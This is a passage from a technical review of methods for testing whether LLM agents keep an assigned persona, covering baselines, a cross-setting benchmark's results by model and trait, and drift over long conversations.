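An older study by Miehling and colleagues is evidence against Li and colleagues' claim. It tested six models on 32 dimensions of personality, politics, ethics and risk. The researchers put statements such as "I like pushing people around" in the system prompt as principles, then asked the model whether it would say other statements of the same kind. They compared its answers with those it gave without any principles. On a scale where 1 is a move from one extreme to the other, a single statement moved Llama-3-8B by an average of 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative. Most models were easier to move in the negative direction. These were small models from 2024 answering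 yes-or-no questions, so the result is weak evidence of how a current agent would behave on a desktop, but it is still a counterexample to the idea that suppression is inherently harder.

The 400-trial probe supports a narrower claim, that each model had particular poles it rarely or never reached, and that these differed between models. For one model they were rudeness and the absence of stories on the desktop, and for the other, long-windedness everywhere. This is plausibly because these poles are far from each model's default behaviour, but the probe didn't measure the defaults.

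### What a run with no persona would add

Li and colleagues infer from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures that its preference for concise answers overrides a verbose persona. The explanation is reasonable, but the argument is circular because it uses the model's failure to ramble as evidence of the preference and then uses the preference to explain that failure. Running the same tasks with no persona would separately measure how concise the model is by default.

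It would also show how much each persona changed. Let *b* now stand for the share of no-persona trials that show the positive pole. If every trial shows one pole or the other, the discrimination score splits into two parts:

*D* = (*p*₊ − *b*) + (*b* − (1 − *p*₋))

The first bracket is how far the positive personas raised the behaviour above the default, and the second is how far the negative personas lowered it. Suppose a model is polite in 90% of trials with no persona, 100% with a polite persona and 30% with a rude one. Its success rate is 100% for expression and only 70% for suppression, even though the polite persona changed its behaviour by 10 percentage points and the rude one by 60. A persona can therefore have a large effect even when the success rate in its arm is low.

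Miehling and colleagues built this comparison into their measure, which they call a steerability index. They represent the model's answers on each dimension as a probability distribution and use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another. The positive index is:

γ⁺ = [*W*(*p*, *p̂*⁺) − *W*(*p*⁺, *p̂*⁺)] / *W*(*p̂*⁺, *p̂*⁻)

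Here *p* is the distribution without steering, and *p*⁺ is the distribution with positive statements in the prompt. *p̂*⁺ and *p̂*⁻ are the distributions that would result if every answer were at the positive or negative extreme. The numerator is how much closer the statements brought the model to the positive extreme, and the denominator is the distance between the extremes. If a single rate replaces each distribution, the index is *p*₊ − *b*.

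A model that already gives the positive answer 80% of the time can move at most 0.2 in the positive direction on this simplified index, but up to 0.8 in the negative direction. Some of the models Miehling and colleagues tested started almost at one extreme, so part of the difference between the positive and negative results may come from how much room the models had to move rather than how readily they responded.

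A no-persona run can also identify tests that an agent would pass anyway. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) measured the default level of 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge scored the models' answers from 0 to 100. The researchers then tried to strengthen each trait, without a persona, by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 by default and the strongest steering raised it by no more than 10 points, and steerable if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10.

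All nine traits related to working as an agent, including resourcefulness and goal-orientation, were natural in both models. If the same defaults held in an adherence test, an agent with a "resourceful" persona would pass even if the tester deleted the persona. Defaults varied more on general traits such as humour and sarcasm. Zeng and colleagues classed three of 19 of these as natural in Qwen3-8B and seven of 18 in gpt-oss-20b, so a tester needs a fresh no-persona run for each model. Their study doesn't show whether a persona could remove a natural trait, because they only tried to strengthen traits. For the agent traits, they also asked models how they would proceed rather than having them do the work.

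### What a persona silent on the trait would add

Other details in a full persona, such as age and job, may also change the measured behaviour. A useful control is the same persona with only the tested trait removed.

Suppose a model writes 150 words with no persona and 160 with a verbose one. With the verbosity line removed from the persona, it writes only 70, because it is then imitating an ordinary person typing into a form. The line has therefore more than doubled the length, though comparing only the first two runs would suggest it had almost no effect. To find the effect of the trait itself, a tester needs both the no-persona run, which shows the model's default behaviour, and the run without the verbosity line, which shows the effect of the rest of the profile.

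An agent isn't necessarily neutral on a trait that its persona leaves out. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a persona's attitude to risk and tested a choice that risk shouldn't affect, such as between a bright orange and a dull grey phone case. Even when the persona included nothing about colour, changing its risk preference changed the choice of colour to some extent in all 13 models tested.

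The paired test used total variation distance to measure how much choices changed between personas. With two options, this is the difference between the personas' probabilities of choosing a given option. If the risk-seeking persona picks the orange case 60% of the time and the cautious one picks it 40% of the time, the distance is 0.20. Any distance above 0.15 counted as a shift.

In 477 simulated decision scenarios run on five open models, stating a colour preference in the persona reduced shifts in the choice to at most 3.6% of scenarios per model. But when the persona explicitly had no colour preference, the choice still shifted in 37.7% to 76.3% of scenarios, depending on the model. Adding "has no preference about message length" to a persona is therefore not a reliable way to create a neutral control. It is safer to delete the line and measure the behaviour, as long as the tester does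 this for the same personas that appear in the two arms. One persona without the line can't represent all the others, because its remaining attributes may shift the behaviour in either direction.

A further check on the paired test is whether changing one trait also changes others. In the same experiment, Li and colleagues judged each trial only on the trait that defined its cell. Their records could also be used to check whether rude personas used fewer emoji than polite ones, or whether verbose personas told more stories. If so, a product tester who compared polite and rude customers would be comparing customers who differed in more than politeness.

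Such side effects can distort a result even when the model describes its persona correctly. Ren and colleagues gave simulated investors a choice between two funds and attached colours to the brochures. The personas had no colour preference, and the models reported this accurately. The colours still changed the estimated effect of risk preference on the investment by 25.5 percentage points.

Other lines in the persona can weaken the trait under test. When Ren and colleagues added a preference for muted colours, risk-seeking personas became less likely to choose a sales region with variable sales. In the simulated scenarios, the effect of risk preference in Qwen3-32B fell to 82% of its original size.

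In a probe the size of Li and colleagues', five no-persona trials in each of the 40 cells would add 200 trials, and five silent-persona trials per cell would add another 200, doubling the total to 800. A tester who can't run both should start with the no-persona trials if the personas are only a line or two long, since they contain little else that could affect the trait. With profiles of several hundred attributes, the silent persona is the more informative comparison.

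## Testing the same trait in surveys, chats, websites and desktop software

A model may follow its persona in a questionnaire but not on a shopping site. In a survey, the agent reads a question and picks from a short list of options. In a chat, someone replies and may disagree. On a website or in a desktop application, the agent also has to navigate, and the one choice that reveals the trait may come after many clicks that reveal nothing about it. Testing the same trait in several settings shows how far a result from one applies to the others.

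In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) studied this question with written tasks. They gave models personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or political stance, then had them fill in surveys, write essays and social media posts, and take part in single-turn and multi-turn conversations. They measured consistency, meaning how coherent a model's responses stay when it has the same persona across tasks and repeated runs. Models were more consistent when the task was more structured and when they had more context. Consistency also varied with the model, the persona and the stereotypes attached to it.

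A model can be consistent without following its persona. If a model with a vegan persona recommends beef in a survey, an essay and a conversation, it is consistent, but its adherence rate is zero. Consistency is more useful for traits the persona leaves out. If a profile specifies only that someone is an economist, a tester can't measure adherence on introversion, but can check whether the model makes the economist equally introverted in a survey and in an essay.

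All five kinds of task in that study end in text. Huang and colleagues' benchmark, AgentPersonaBench, published in October 2026, adds tasks that end in the outcomes of actions, such as purchases and saved files. Its 2,460 tasks cover 867 traits and comprise 502 surveys, 565 chats, 707 website tasks and 686 desktop application tasks. They published it with results for 20 model configurations from eight developers.

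### Testing a trait without naming it

Every trait in the benchmark is latent, like the vegan diet in the restaurant task. Huang and colleagues don't tell the agent it is being tested, and they keep the answer key where the agent can't read it.

An agent that fails such a task may have overlooked the diet, or noticed it and still chosen a cheaper dish. Repeating the task with the diet mentioned in the instructions shows whether the agent can follow the diet when reminded.

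A latent trait may have no measurable effect. Li and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 simulated shoppers per model about a new price for the board game Candy Land. When Claude Opus 4.8 played the shoppers, 18.4% of those with cost-sensitive personas hesitated at the price, compared with 32.4% of those who preferred premium products. This is the reverse of the expected pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. In a chat task that asked whether users would keep using an assistant, answers did differ by the persona's declared level of trust, and all three models tested put the four trust groups in the same order.

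Li and colleagues conclude that persona effects are clearest when the trait is directly relevant to the task. Relevance can't fully explain this, because cost sensitivity is relevant to a price.

### How the researchers build a task

Each task in AgentPersonaBench takes shape in four steps:

1. Draw a trait, such as a vegan diet, and a contrast value.
2. Sample a complete persona that has the trait and put the whole profile in the system prompt. The text is identical, character for character, in all four settings.
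3. Write an everyday errand in which the trait and its contrast value lead to different decisions, then stage it as a survey, a chat, a website or a desktop application.
4. Write a check that reads what the agent leaves behind, such as its selected options, submitted order or saved file. For open conversation, the check is a judge with a rubric.

Starting from the trait lets the researchers work through a list of traits. If they started from a persona, they would probably keep choosing its most striking traits.

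The benchmark's coverage is uneven. Of its 2,460 tasks, 1,404 concern interests such as food, sport and media, and only six concern professional traits, so an overall score mostly reflects how well a model acts on its persona's tastes. Many scenarios also lack a version for some settings, partly because the researchers dropped weaker survey and chat versions during their review. Only 154 single-trait scenarios exist in all four settings.

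### One diet, four settings

The vegan task shows what stays the same between settings and what changes.

In the **survey**, the agent picks one dish in each of three questions, for example a chickpea curry or a beef lasagna, and all three choices have to be plant-based.

**Chat.** The agent plays a user who asks an AI assistant for dinner recommendations. The assistant follows a script to tempt the user with animal products over several turns, with lines like "just one salmon night?" A judge reads the conversation and passes the agent only if it refused every animal product.

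**Website.** The agent orders from the mock restaurant site, and a program checks the order against ingredient data hidden from the agent.

In the desktop test, the agent orders through a program called QuickBite. It sees the screen as an image and operates the program through its interface. The check uses the order that QuickBite recorded.

The agent has to find suitable dishes on the website and the desktop, but turn down unsuitable ones in the chat. A partner who pleads for one salmon night could pressure the agent to give in, but the chat may also make the trait easier to remember, because the plea strongly implies that the user normally avoids fish.

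The task that tests three coding habits (no comments, two-space indentation and minimal error handling) changes even more across the four settings. In the survey, the agent writes a function as a work sample for an annual developer survey. On the website, it writes and tests the function on a coding platform, and on the desktop it types the function into a code editor. In the chat, an AI coding assistant writes the function, and the agent has up to four turns to request revisions until the code matches its persona's habits. The agent has to notice an unwanted comment and object to it, and the assistant has to make the change, so an agent that would never write a comment itself could still fail by accepting one from the assistant.

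### Ruling out other ways to pass

Huang and colleagues checked every candidate task with an automated audit and then a human review to see whether an agent could pass it without using its persona.

Part of the audit checks for leaks by scanning everything the agent can see, including the data behind an application, for the name of the trait or any marker of the right answer. A task may list a dish's ingredients, because the agent still has to work out that they suit a vegan. The audit rejects the task if a label marks the dish as the correct choice.

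The audit also tests strategies that ignore the content of the answers, such as always picking the first option. If every plant-based dish came first on its list, an agent with this position bias could pass the vegan survey without reading the menu. The survey tasks randomise the order of the options to prevent this.

Random guessing is another content-blind strategy, and it passes the vegan survey 12.5% of the time. To see how much this matters, suppose an agent acts on its diet in a share *a* of trials and guesses in the rest. Its pass rate *r* is:

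*r* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.125

An agent that passes 80% of such surveys has acted on its diet in about 77% of them, and one that passes 50% has done so in about 43%. The correction is larger for agents that pass less often. If the agent had to choose only one dish, it would have a 50% chance of passing by guessing, and a pass rate of 80% would mean it had acted on its diet in only 60% of the surveys.

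The audit also verifies that the persona has the trait and that the number of answers and the pass threshold are equivalent in all settings. The researchers test each check with made-up submissions, some correct, some partly correct and some malformed, to confirm that only the fully correct ones pass.

Human reviewers then look for problems that a program would miss. One is an instruction that reveals the persona without naming it, such as "never mentions alcohol" for a teetotal persona. Another is a task that an agent can pass by choosing on price alone, for example because the vegan dish is also the cheapest. Fourteen reviewers left 504 reviews covering 3,882 candidate tasks, and nobody reviewed their own. They sent 1,957 tasks, about half, back for revision at least once.

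These safeguards don't measure what a model would choose by default. All the published rates also come from personas with the trait, so they cover only the positive arm of a paired test. A tester could add the negative arm by running the same tasks with meat-eating personas and reversing the check.

### Results by model

The table gives the percentage of tasks in which a model passed every check, for 13 of the 20 configurations. All ran with medium reasoning where the model allowed that setting. A dash means the model can't read images and so couldn't do the desktop tasks.

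| Model | Survey | Chat | Website | Desktop | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.3 | 79.6 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 84.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3 | 79.9 | 85.3 | 81.8 | 82.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.3 | 80.7 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 82.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 86.7 | 71.3 | 78.6 | 69.3 | 76.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.1 | 65.2 | 72.0 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.7 | 68.2 | 72.0 | 66.3 | 71.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 79.0 | 53.7 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 70.1 |
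| Grok 4.6 | 81.7 | 52.9 | 70.7 | 69.9 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 85.3 | 51.9 | 68.6 | – | 68.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 72.1 | 54.6 | 66.9 | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 79.3 | 62.7 | 60.0 | – | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.7 | 46.9 | 56.0 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.7 | 42.0 | 44.3 | – | 50.5 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest overall pass rate, but its small lead over Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra comes from surveys and desktop applications, where the software connecting the model to the task differs between developers. On 1,086 chat and website tasks, for which 18 models used the same software, GPT-6 Astra passed 84.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 84.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 83.3%. The models differ more in cost, with Gemini 3.8 Flash at about 9 cents per task and GPT-6 Astra at about 87 cents.

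Seventeen of the 20 configurations did best in surveys, which fits Reusens and colleagues' finding that models are more consistent in structured tasks. Fifteen did worst in chat, four OpenAI models did worst in desktop software, and GLM-5.3 did worst on websites.

The three leading models varied much less between settings than most of the others. Claude Opus 5.5's scores in its best and worst settings differ by about 5 points, while the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 85.3% in surveys and 51.9% in chats. That version scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra in surveys, so a tester who chose a model by its survey results could pick one that fails to maintain its persona in about half of chats.

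### Results by kind of trait

The drop in chat also depends on the trait. The next table gives the median pass rate (%) of 19 models for ten of the benchmark's 16 categories.

| Kind of trait | Survey | Chat | Website | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 81.2 | 49.3 | 68.1 | 73.0 |
| Media | 85.1 | 49.0 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| Hobbies | 80.8 | 49.3 | 54.1 | 64.9 |
| Sports | 66.7 | 34.4 | 52.9 | 48.4 |
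| Worldview | 82.4 | 59.3 | 83.7 | 73.4 |
| Motivation | 86.2 | 87.8 | 86.2 | 73.5 |
| Attitude to risk | 75.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 82.4 |
| Health and lifestyle | 100.0 | 71.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Big Five personality | 64.3 | 78.6 | 76.7 | 71.9 |
| Communication | 60.0 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 70.4 |

Pass rates fall most for everyday tastes when testing moves from surveys to chats, with the median dropping by about 32 points for food and 36 for media. Huang and colleagues attribute this to models being swayed by counter-proposals when they make concrete choices about what to consume. The rates for motivation and attitude to risk stay much closer to their survey levels, while the rate for worldview falls by 23 points.

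The vegan diet belongs to the health category rather than food, and health is one of the categories in which models do best. A vegan diet rules out salmon, but someone who loves Thai food can accept an occasional Italian dinner without contradicting themselves. Some failures in the food category may therefore be changes of mind that a real person would also make under friendly persuasion. Checking this would require people with the same tastes to take part in the same chats.

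The medians don't show the large difference between strong and weak models. The best current models can maintain a taste in conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 89.9% of food tasks in surveys and 90.5% in chats, and GPT-6 Astra passed 87.0% and 85.5%. Grok 4.6 fell from 88.4% in surveys to 40.3% in chats, and DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 75.4% to 20.3%.

Some of the categories are small. The published percentages imply only seven health chats, so a median of 71.4% means five passes out of seven. The risk category has about eight surveys and ten chats, too few to show that risk attitudes score higher in chats. Big Five and communication traits also scored lowest in surveys. Those results come from small numbers of tasks too, but they cast some doubt on the idea that a survey is always the easiest test.

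A task that tests several traits counts toward the pass rate of every category it covers, and one failed check fails the whole task. The pass rate for food can therefore fall because the agent got a hobby wrong. In the sports category, the median model passed 72.7% of tasks with one trait and 44.4% of those with several.

### The same scenarios in all four settings

The overall rates come from different sets of tasks, since the 502 surveys don't cover the same set of errands as the 565 chats. For a fairer comparison, Huang and colleagues selected 140 scenarios that tested the same trait with the same persona and errand in every setting. The scenarios involve 44 personas, and six OpenAI models completed all 140.

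Matching the scenarios removed the chat disadvantage for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the six models, which passed 85.0% of them as surveys and 85.7% as chats. GPT-5.6 Luna did 15.7 points worse in chat, and the other four models did 5.7 to 12.9 points worse. The desktop gap was more consistent, since all six models did better in surveys than on the desktop. The gap was 18.6 points for GPT-6 Sol and 24.3 for GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Astra's was 5.0 points, with a 95% interval from −4.0 to 15.4, so it may have no real disadvantage on the desktop.

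Models are less likely to pass a scenario in all four settings than in any one of them. GPT-6 Astra passed between 80.0% and 89.3% of the scenarios in each setting, but only 64.3% in all four. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 85.7% of the scenarios when they were presented as surveys, but 37.9% in all four settings.

A drop like this is partly a matter of arithmetic. GPT-6 Astra passed 119 surveys, 120 chats, 125 website tasks and 112 desktop tasks out of 140 each. If its failures in one setting had nothing to do with its failures in another, the share of scenarios passed in all four would be:

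0.850 × 0.857 × 0.893 × 0.800 ≈ 0.52

If the model's failures in each setting were independent, it would have passed about 73 scenarios in every setting, but it passed 90. If its failures had overlapped as much as possible, it would have passed 112, the same number it passed in the desktop setting. Its failures therefore tend to occur in the same scenarios, but the overlap is far from complete. GPT-5.6 Luna shows the same pattern, with an observed pass rate of 37.9% compared with about 28% if its failures were independent.

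The scenarios that a model failed in every setting also suggest that failures cluster. If failures were independent, GPT-6 Astra would have a 0.05% chance of failing any given scenario in all four settings, for an expected total of less than 0.1 across 140 scenarios. But each of the six models failed between two and five scenarios in all four. This may happen because the trait is hard to act on in any medium, another line of the profile competes with it, or the errand can be read in a way that the check doesn't allow. On the larger set of 1,086 chat and website tasks, all 18 models failed the same 12. Those 12 are the first to inspect for faults in the task itself.

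Many other failures occurred in only one setting. Of the scenarios that a model failed at least once, it failed 43.9% to 62.0% in exactly one setting, depending on the model. GPT-6 Astra had 12 scenarios that it failed only on the desktop, and GPT-5.6 Luna had 17.

Testers who can afford only surveys need to know how well a survey predicts behaviour elsewhere. Of the 119 scenarios that GPT-6 Astra passed as surveys, it failed 17 (14.3%) on the desktop. For GPT-5.6 Luna it was 37 of 120 (30.8%). A survey is still informative, because scenarios that a model failed as surveys went much worse on the desktop:

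| Desktop failures | After a survey pass | After a survey failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17 of 119 (14.3%) | 11 of 21 (52.4%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37 of 120 (30.8%) | 13 of 20 (65.0%) |

A quick survey can therefore identify many of the traits that will fail in an application. Passing the survey is less reliable evidence than failing it, especially for a less capable model, because nearly a third of GPT-5.6 Luna's survey passes didn't carry over to applications.

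Individual results can also differ between settings when the averages are nearly equal. GPT-6 Astra passed 106 scenarios as both surveys and chats, another 13 only as surveys, and 14 only as chats. The totals were almost the same, but 27 results (19.3%) differed. Some of these differences probably have nothing to do with the setting, because between 8% and 26% of results changed when the researchers repeated identical tasks with two other GPT-6 models.

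### What a gap between settings can't show

The matched scenarios keep the persona, trait and errand the same, but several other things change between settings. The chat adds a partner who argues against the trait, and the desktop adds screenshots and mouse clicks. The website and desktop tasks take more steps than a questionnaire, and each setting has its own check. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their results show where the failures occur but not what causes them.

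Desktop failures are the hardest to interpret. An agent that chooses the curry but accidentally clicks on the lasagna next to it leaves the same record as one that chose the lasagna. The researchers exclude runs that crashed or never finished, but a completed order with a wrong click still counts as a failure to follow the persona. A tester could estimate how often this happens by telling the agent which dish to order in the same application. If it gets 5% of those orders wrong, such errors could account for about 5 points of the desktop gap.

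The lower adherence in the chat than in the survey has at least two possible causes, the partner's persuasion and the conversation itself. Running the same chat with a partner who offers meat and plant-based dishes without recommending either would separate them. If adherence returned to the survey level, persuasion would be the likely cause. Reusens and colleagues found that additional context makes models more consistent, which is some reason to doubt that conversation alone lowers adherence.

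The matched comparison also covers only OpenAI's models. In the full benchmark, the desktop was the worst setting for four of them but the second-best for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A matched comparison of those last two models might show a much smaller desktop gap.

### Why Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher in the MatrAIx probe

Claude Opus 4.8 followed its persona in 91.5% of trials in Li and colleagues' 400-trial probe but passed 74.0% of the tasks in AgentPersonaBench. Both tests used full personas and the same four kinds of setting, so the gap must come mostly from the tasks and the scoring.

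The largest part of the 17.5-point gap between the probe and the benchmark comes from tasks that test several traits. Each probe trial tested one trait, while about half of the benchmark's tasks test several and require the agent to get them all right. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 84.4% of the benchmark's single-trait tasks and 63.9% of those with several traits. Comparing only single-trait tests reduces the gap to 7.1 points.

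Temptation probably explains much of the rest. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 92 of 100 chats in the probe, but it passed 65.2% of chats in the benchmark, where the partner pushes against the trait. Chat was its worst setting in the benchmark, and the desktop was its second best. In the probe, the desktop was its worst. Which setting is hardest therefore depends on the situations the tester creates in it.

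The two tests also examine different behaviour. The probe's ten traits concern style, while most of the benchmark's traits appear only if the agent makes a particular choice. The Candy Land survey supports the idea that traits are harder to express in decisions than in style. The same model wrote in its personas' style but did not make its cost-sensitive shoppers more hesitant about a price.

The benchmark's results by category, however, are evidence against a general rule that decisions are harder than style. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 90.1% of motivation tasks, which depend on choices, but only 68.8% of communication tasks, the category closest to the probe's writing traits. The scoring may explain the low figure for communication. In the probe, a judge decided whether a reply was terse overall, whereas the benchmark sets a limit of 20 words, so a 25-word reply could satisfy the judge but exceed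 the limit.

GPT-5.6 Sol passed 80.8% of the benchmark's single-trait tasks, slightly more than its 79.2% in the probe, so the benchmark isn't harder for every model. Its failure to ramble lowered its probe score. Claude Opus 4.8 led it by about 12 points in the probe but by only 3.6 on the benchmark's single-trait tasks. A tester choosing between two models should therefore check that the test includes the traits and situations the agents will meet in use.

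## Testing whether a trait lasts under pressure and over long conversations

An agent with a terse persona may answer the first question in ten words and the twentieth in three paragraphs. This loss of a declared trait during an interaction is called drift, and a test that checks only the first reply can't detect it. Huang and colleagues tested single sessions and left use over days or weeks to future work.

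Drift has several possible causes. The persona is a fixed piece of text at the start of a growing conversation, so it makes up a shrinking share of what the model reads. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites the hypothesis that the model therefore gives it less and less weight. The agent's own replies become part of the text it continues, so one long answer may make another more likely. Models also tend to agree with the people they talk to, which makes a stubborn or rude persona hard to keep up.

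In a 2024 study, Kenneth Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself, as cited in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026).

### Measuring at fixed points

It is better to question the agent in a copy of the conversation than in the original, because a question such as "Are you still vegan?" reminds the agent of its diet and may restore the trait. The tester can copy the conversation after replies 1, 10 and 20, ask the same question in each copy and then discard the copy, so that the question never appears in the original.

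In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) used this approach with seven models and eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and the computer HAL 9000. They generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds, cut each one off at ten evenly spaced points, from before the first round to the end, and asked the same test questions at every point. Some dialogues were interviews about the character, while others consisted of ordinary requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe. They repeated everything without a persona.

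The agents drifted out of character in both kinds of dialogue, but faster when the user made ordinary requests. In personality interviews, their scores moved from those of their characters towards those of the same model with no persona. The researchers also counted the word patterns that distinguished the characters' answers from no-persona answers, and found 41% fewer at the end of the dialogues than at the start. All the dialogues fitted within the models' context windows, so the models could still read the persona at the end. Larger models lost less of the character but still lost some.

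Other scores can improve as a persona fades. At first, the characters answered more harmful requests than the no-persona models did, but they refused more of them as the dialogues went on. A tester who tracked only refusals would see an improvement and miss the loss of the persona.

### Self-descriptions outlast behaviour

An agent may still describe itself correctly after its behaviour has changed. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this with personas that had high, moderate or low levels of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), plus a default condition with no persona. The seven models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each agent rated itself on an ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro also served as observers. They used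 the observer's version of the same questionnaire to rate what each agent had written, without seeing its persona.

In the first experiment, agents described a typical workday in 3,473 separate runs. Results were stable across runs. The assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-ratings and 89.5% of the variance in observer ratings, and only about 7% was unexplained variation between runs. But self-ratings showed a problem even in the default condition, where agents with no persona rated themselves 14.7 on average and observers rated their texts 2.2.

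The second experiment had 1,370 conversations of 18 turns with a neutral partner who asked simple, open questions. The average scores were:

| Persona | Self-rating, turn 6 | Self-rating, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 12 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High ADHD | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate ADHD | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Low ADHD | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
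| None | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Self-ratings hardly changed, but observers saw fewer and fewer symptoms in the high- and moderate-ADHD personas. For high-ADHD personas, the observer score fell by 5.5 points with GPT 5.1 and by 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Low-ADHD personas started with almost no symptoms and were already close to the default, so a test of only those personas would have found no drift.

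The table probably understates the decline, because the observers rated everything the agent had said so far. If they gave equal weight to each third of the conversation, the high-ADHD scores for the separate thirds would be about 17.5, 13.1 and 11.4. However, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that the scores may have fallen because the topic changed, leaving fewer occasions to show symptoms, or because the observers judged longer texts differently.

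A follow-up by some of the same researchers avoided the accumulation problem by rating each block of four turns separately. Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.6 35B played a student with moderate or high ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Four judges scored each block from 0 to 54. In the 200 conversations without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 in the first block to 7.6 in the last. According to the fitted trend, about 8 of those 20 points were lost between the first and second blocks. Some of that early loss may be natural, since people often say more about themselves at the start of a conversation.

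The other 1,000 conversations tested ways of reducing drift. The agent's final score was:

- 10.9 with a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona, given three times
- 13.2 with the full persona repeated three times
- 18.9 when another model checked which symptoms had changed and wrote the agent a specific correction

The partner never saw these messages. The last result suggests that a lack of chances to show symptoms can't explain most of the drift, because agents showed many more symptoms in the same kind of conversation when told what was missing. But none of the methods prevented drift entirely, and a tester who uses them measures the agent and the reminders together.

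### The pull of the default assistant

*The Assistant Axis* studies the default assistant character that a model must depart from to play a persona. The researchers recorded the activations (internal numerical states) of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B while the models played 275 roles and while they answered in their default character. They defined the axis as the average default activation minus the average activation across the roles that a model fully played. A reply's position on this axis shows how close the model is to its default character. Roles such as consultant and reviewer are near the assistant end, while roles such as ghost and bard are far from it.

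Moving the activations along the axis also changed behaviour. When Qwen was given the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

The researchers then held conversations of up to 15 turns with models that had no persona. The models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing help, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In *Persistent Personas?*, the drift went the other way, with characters fading into the default. Practical requests may pull a model towards its assistant character, while emotional or philosophical ones pull it away. This would explain both results, as well as why characters faded faster during ordinary requests, but neither study tested it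 directly.

The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where a reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. A trait missing from one reply may therefore return when the subject changes. Testers should ask the same questions at every checkpoint, because if they compared an early reply about childhood with a late one about a recipe, they would confuse drift with a change of subject.

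### Drift or adaptation to the partner

A change in behaviour can also be a reasonable response to the conversation partner. The tester can run the same task without a partner to find out how the partner affects the behaviour.

The early study *LLM Agents in Interaction* (Frisch and Giulianelli, 2024) shows why this control matters. GPT-3.5 agents given either a "creative" or an "analytical" personality wrote a personal story, alone or after reading one by an agent of the other type. When agents wrote alone, a simple classifier that counted categories of words identified the writer's personality with 98.5% accuracy. When they had read the other agent's story, their language moved towards their partner's and accuracy fell to 66%, where guessing would give about 50%.

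Their questionnaire answers showed a different pattern. The analytical agents' scores moved towards the creative agents' after interaction, but moved even further after writing alone. Without the solo condition, the researchers could easily have mistaken this instability for the partner's influence.

*Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of agents debating 100 topics, such as whether public transport should be free. Each agent was assigned a high or low level of every Big Five trait. GPT-4o's word use matched its assigned level of agreeableness in 68% of cases when it debated GPT-4o-mini, 65% when it debated Llama 3.3 70B, and 52% when it debated DeepSeek 67B. The partner therefore seems to affect how well a trait shows. However, DeepSeek often failed to follow the debate instructions, so the lower match may have been due to disorderly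 debates rather than DeepSeek's personality.

The four models that took part in the debates also judged them, as did Qwen 2.5 14B. The judges often disagreed, especially about extraversion, where their agreement as measured by Fleiss' kappa was between 0.10 and 0.29 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Bhandari and colleagues also scored each debate as a whole, so their results don't show whether a trait faded or was weak from the start.

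A persona that changes its behaviour for a good reason is different from one that gives in to pressure. Buying a more expensive kettle after learning that the cheaper one is a fire hazard is consistent with a frugal persona, but buying it because the seller asked three times is not. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a benchmark of whether assistants keep an accurate picture of their users. Its dialogues first establish facts about the user, then introduce passing moods and ambiguous remarks, and finally apply pressure. A persona test can follow the same order, then ask an ordinary question after the pressure stops to see whether the trait returns.

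### Pressure to hide a trait

The chat partner in AgentPersonaBench tempts the agent to abandon its trait. *MafiaPersona*, a benchmark presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, instead uses a game in which an agent that reveals its trait in what it says is less likely to survive. Seven agents play Mafia, where a few players secretly work against the others and everyone argues about whom to eliminate.

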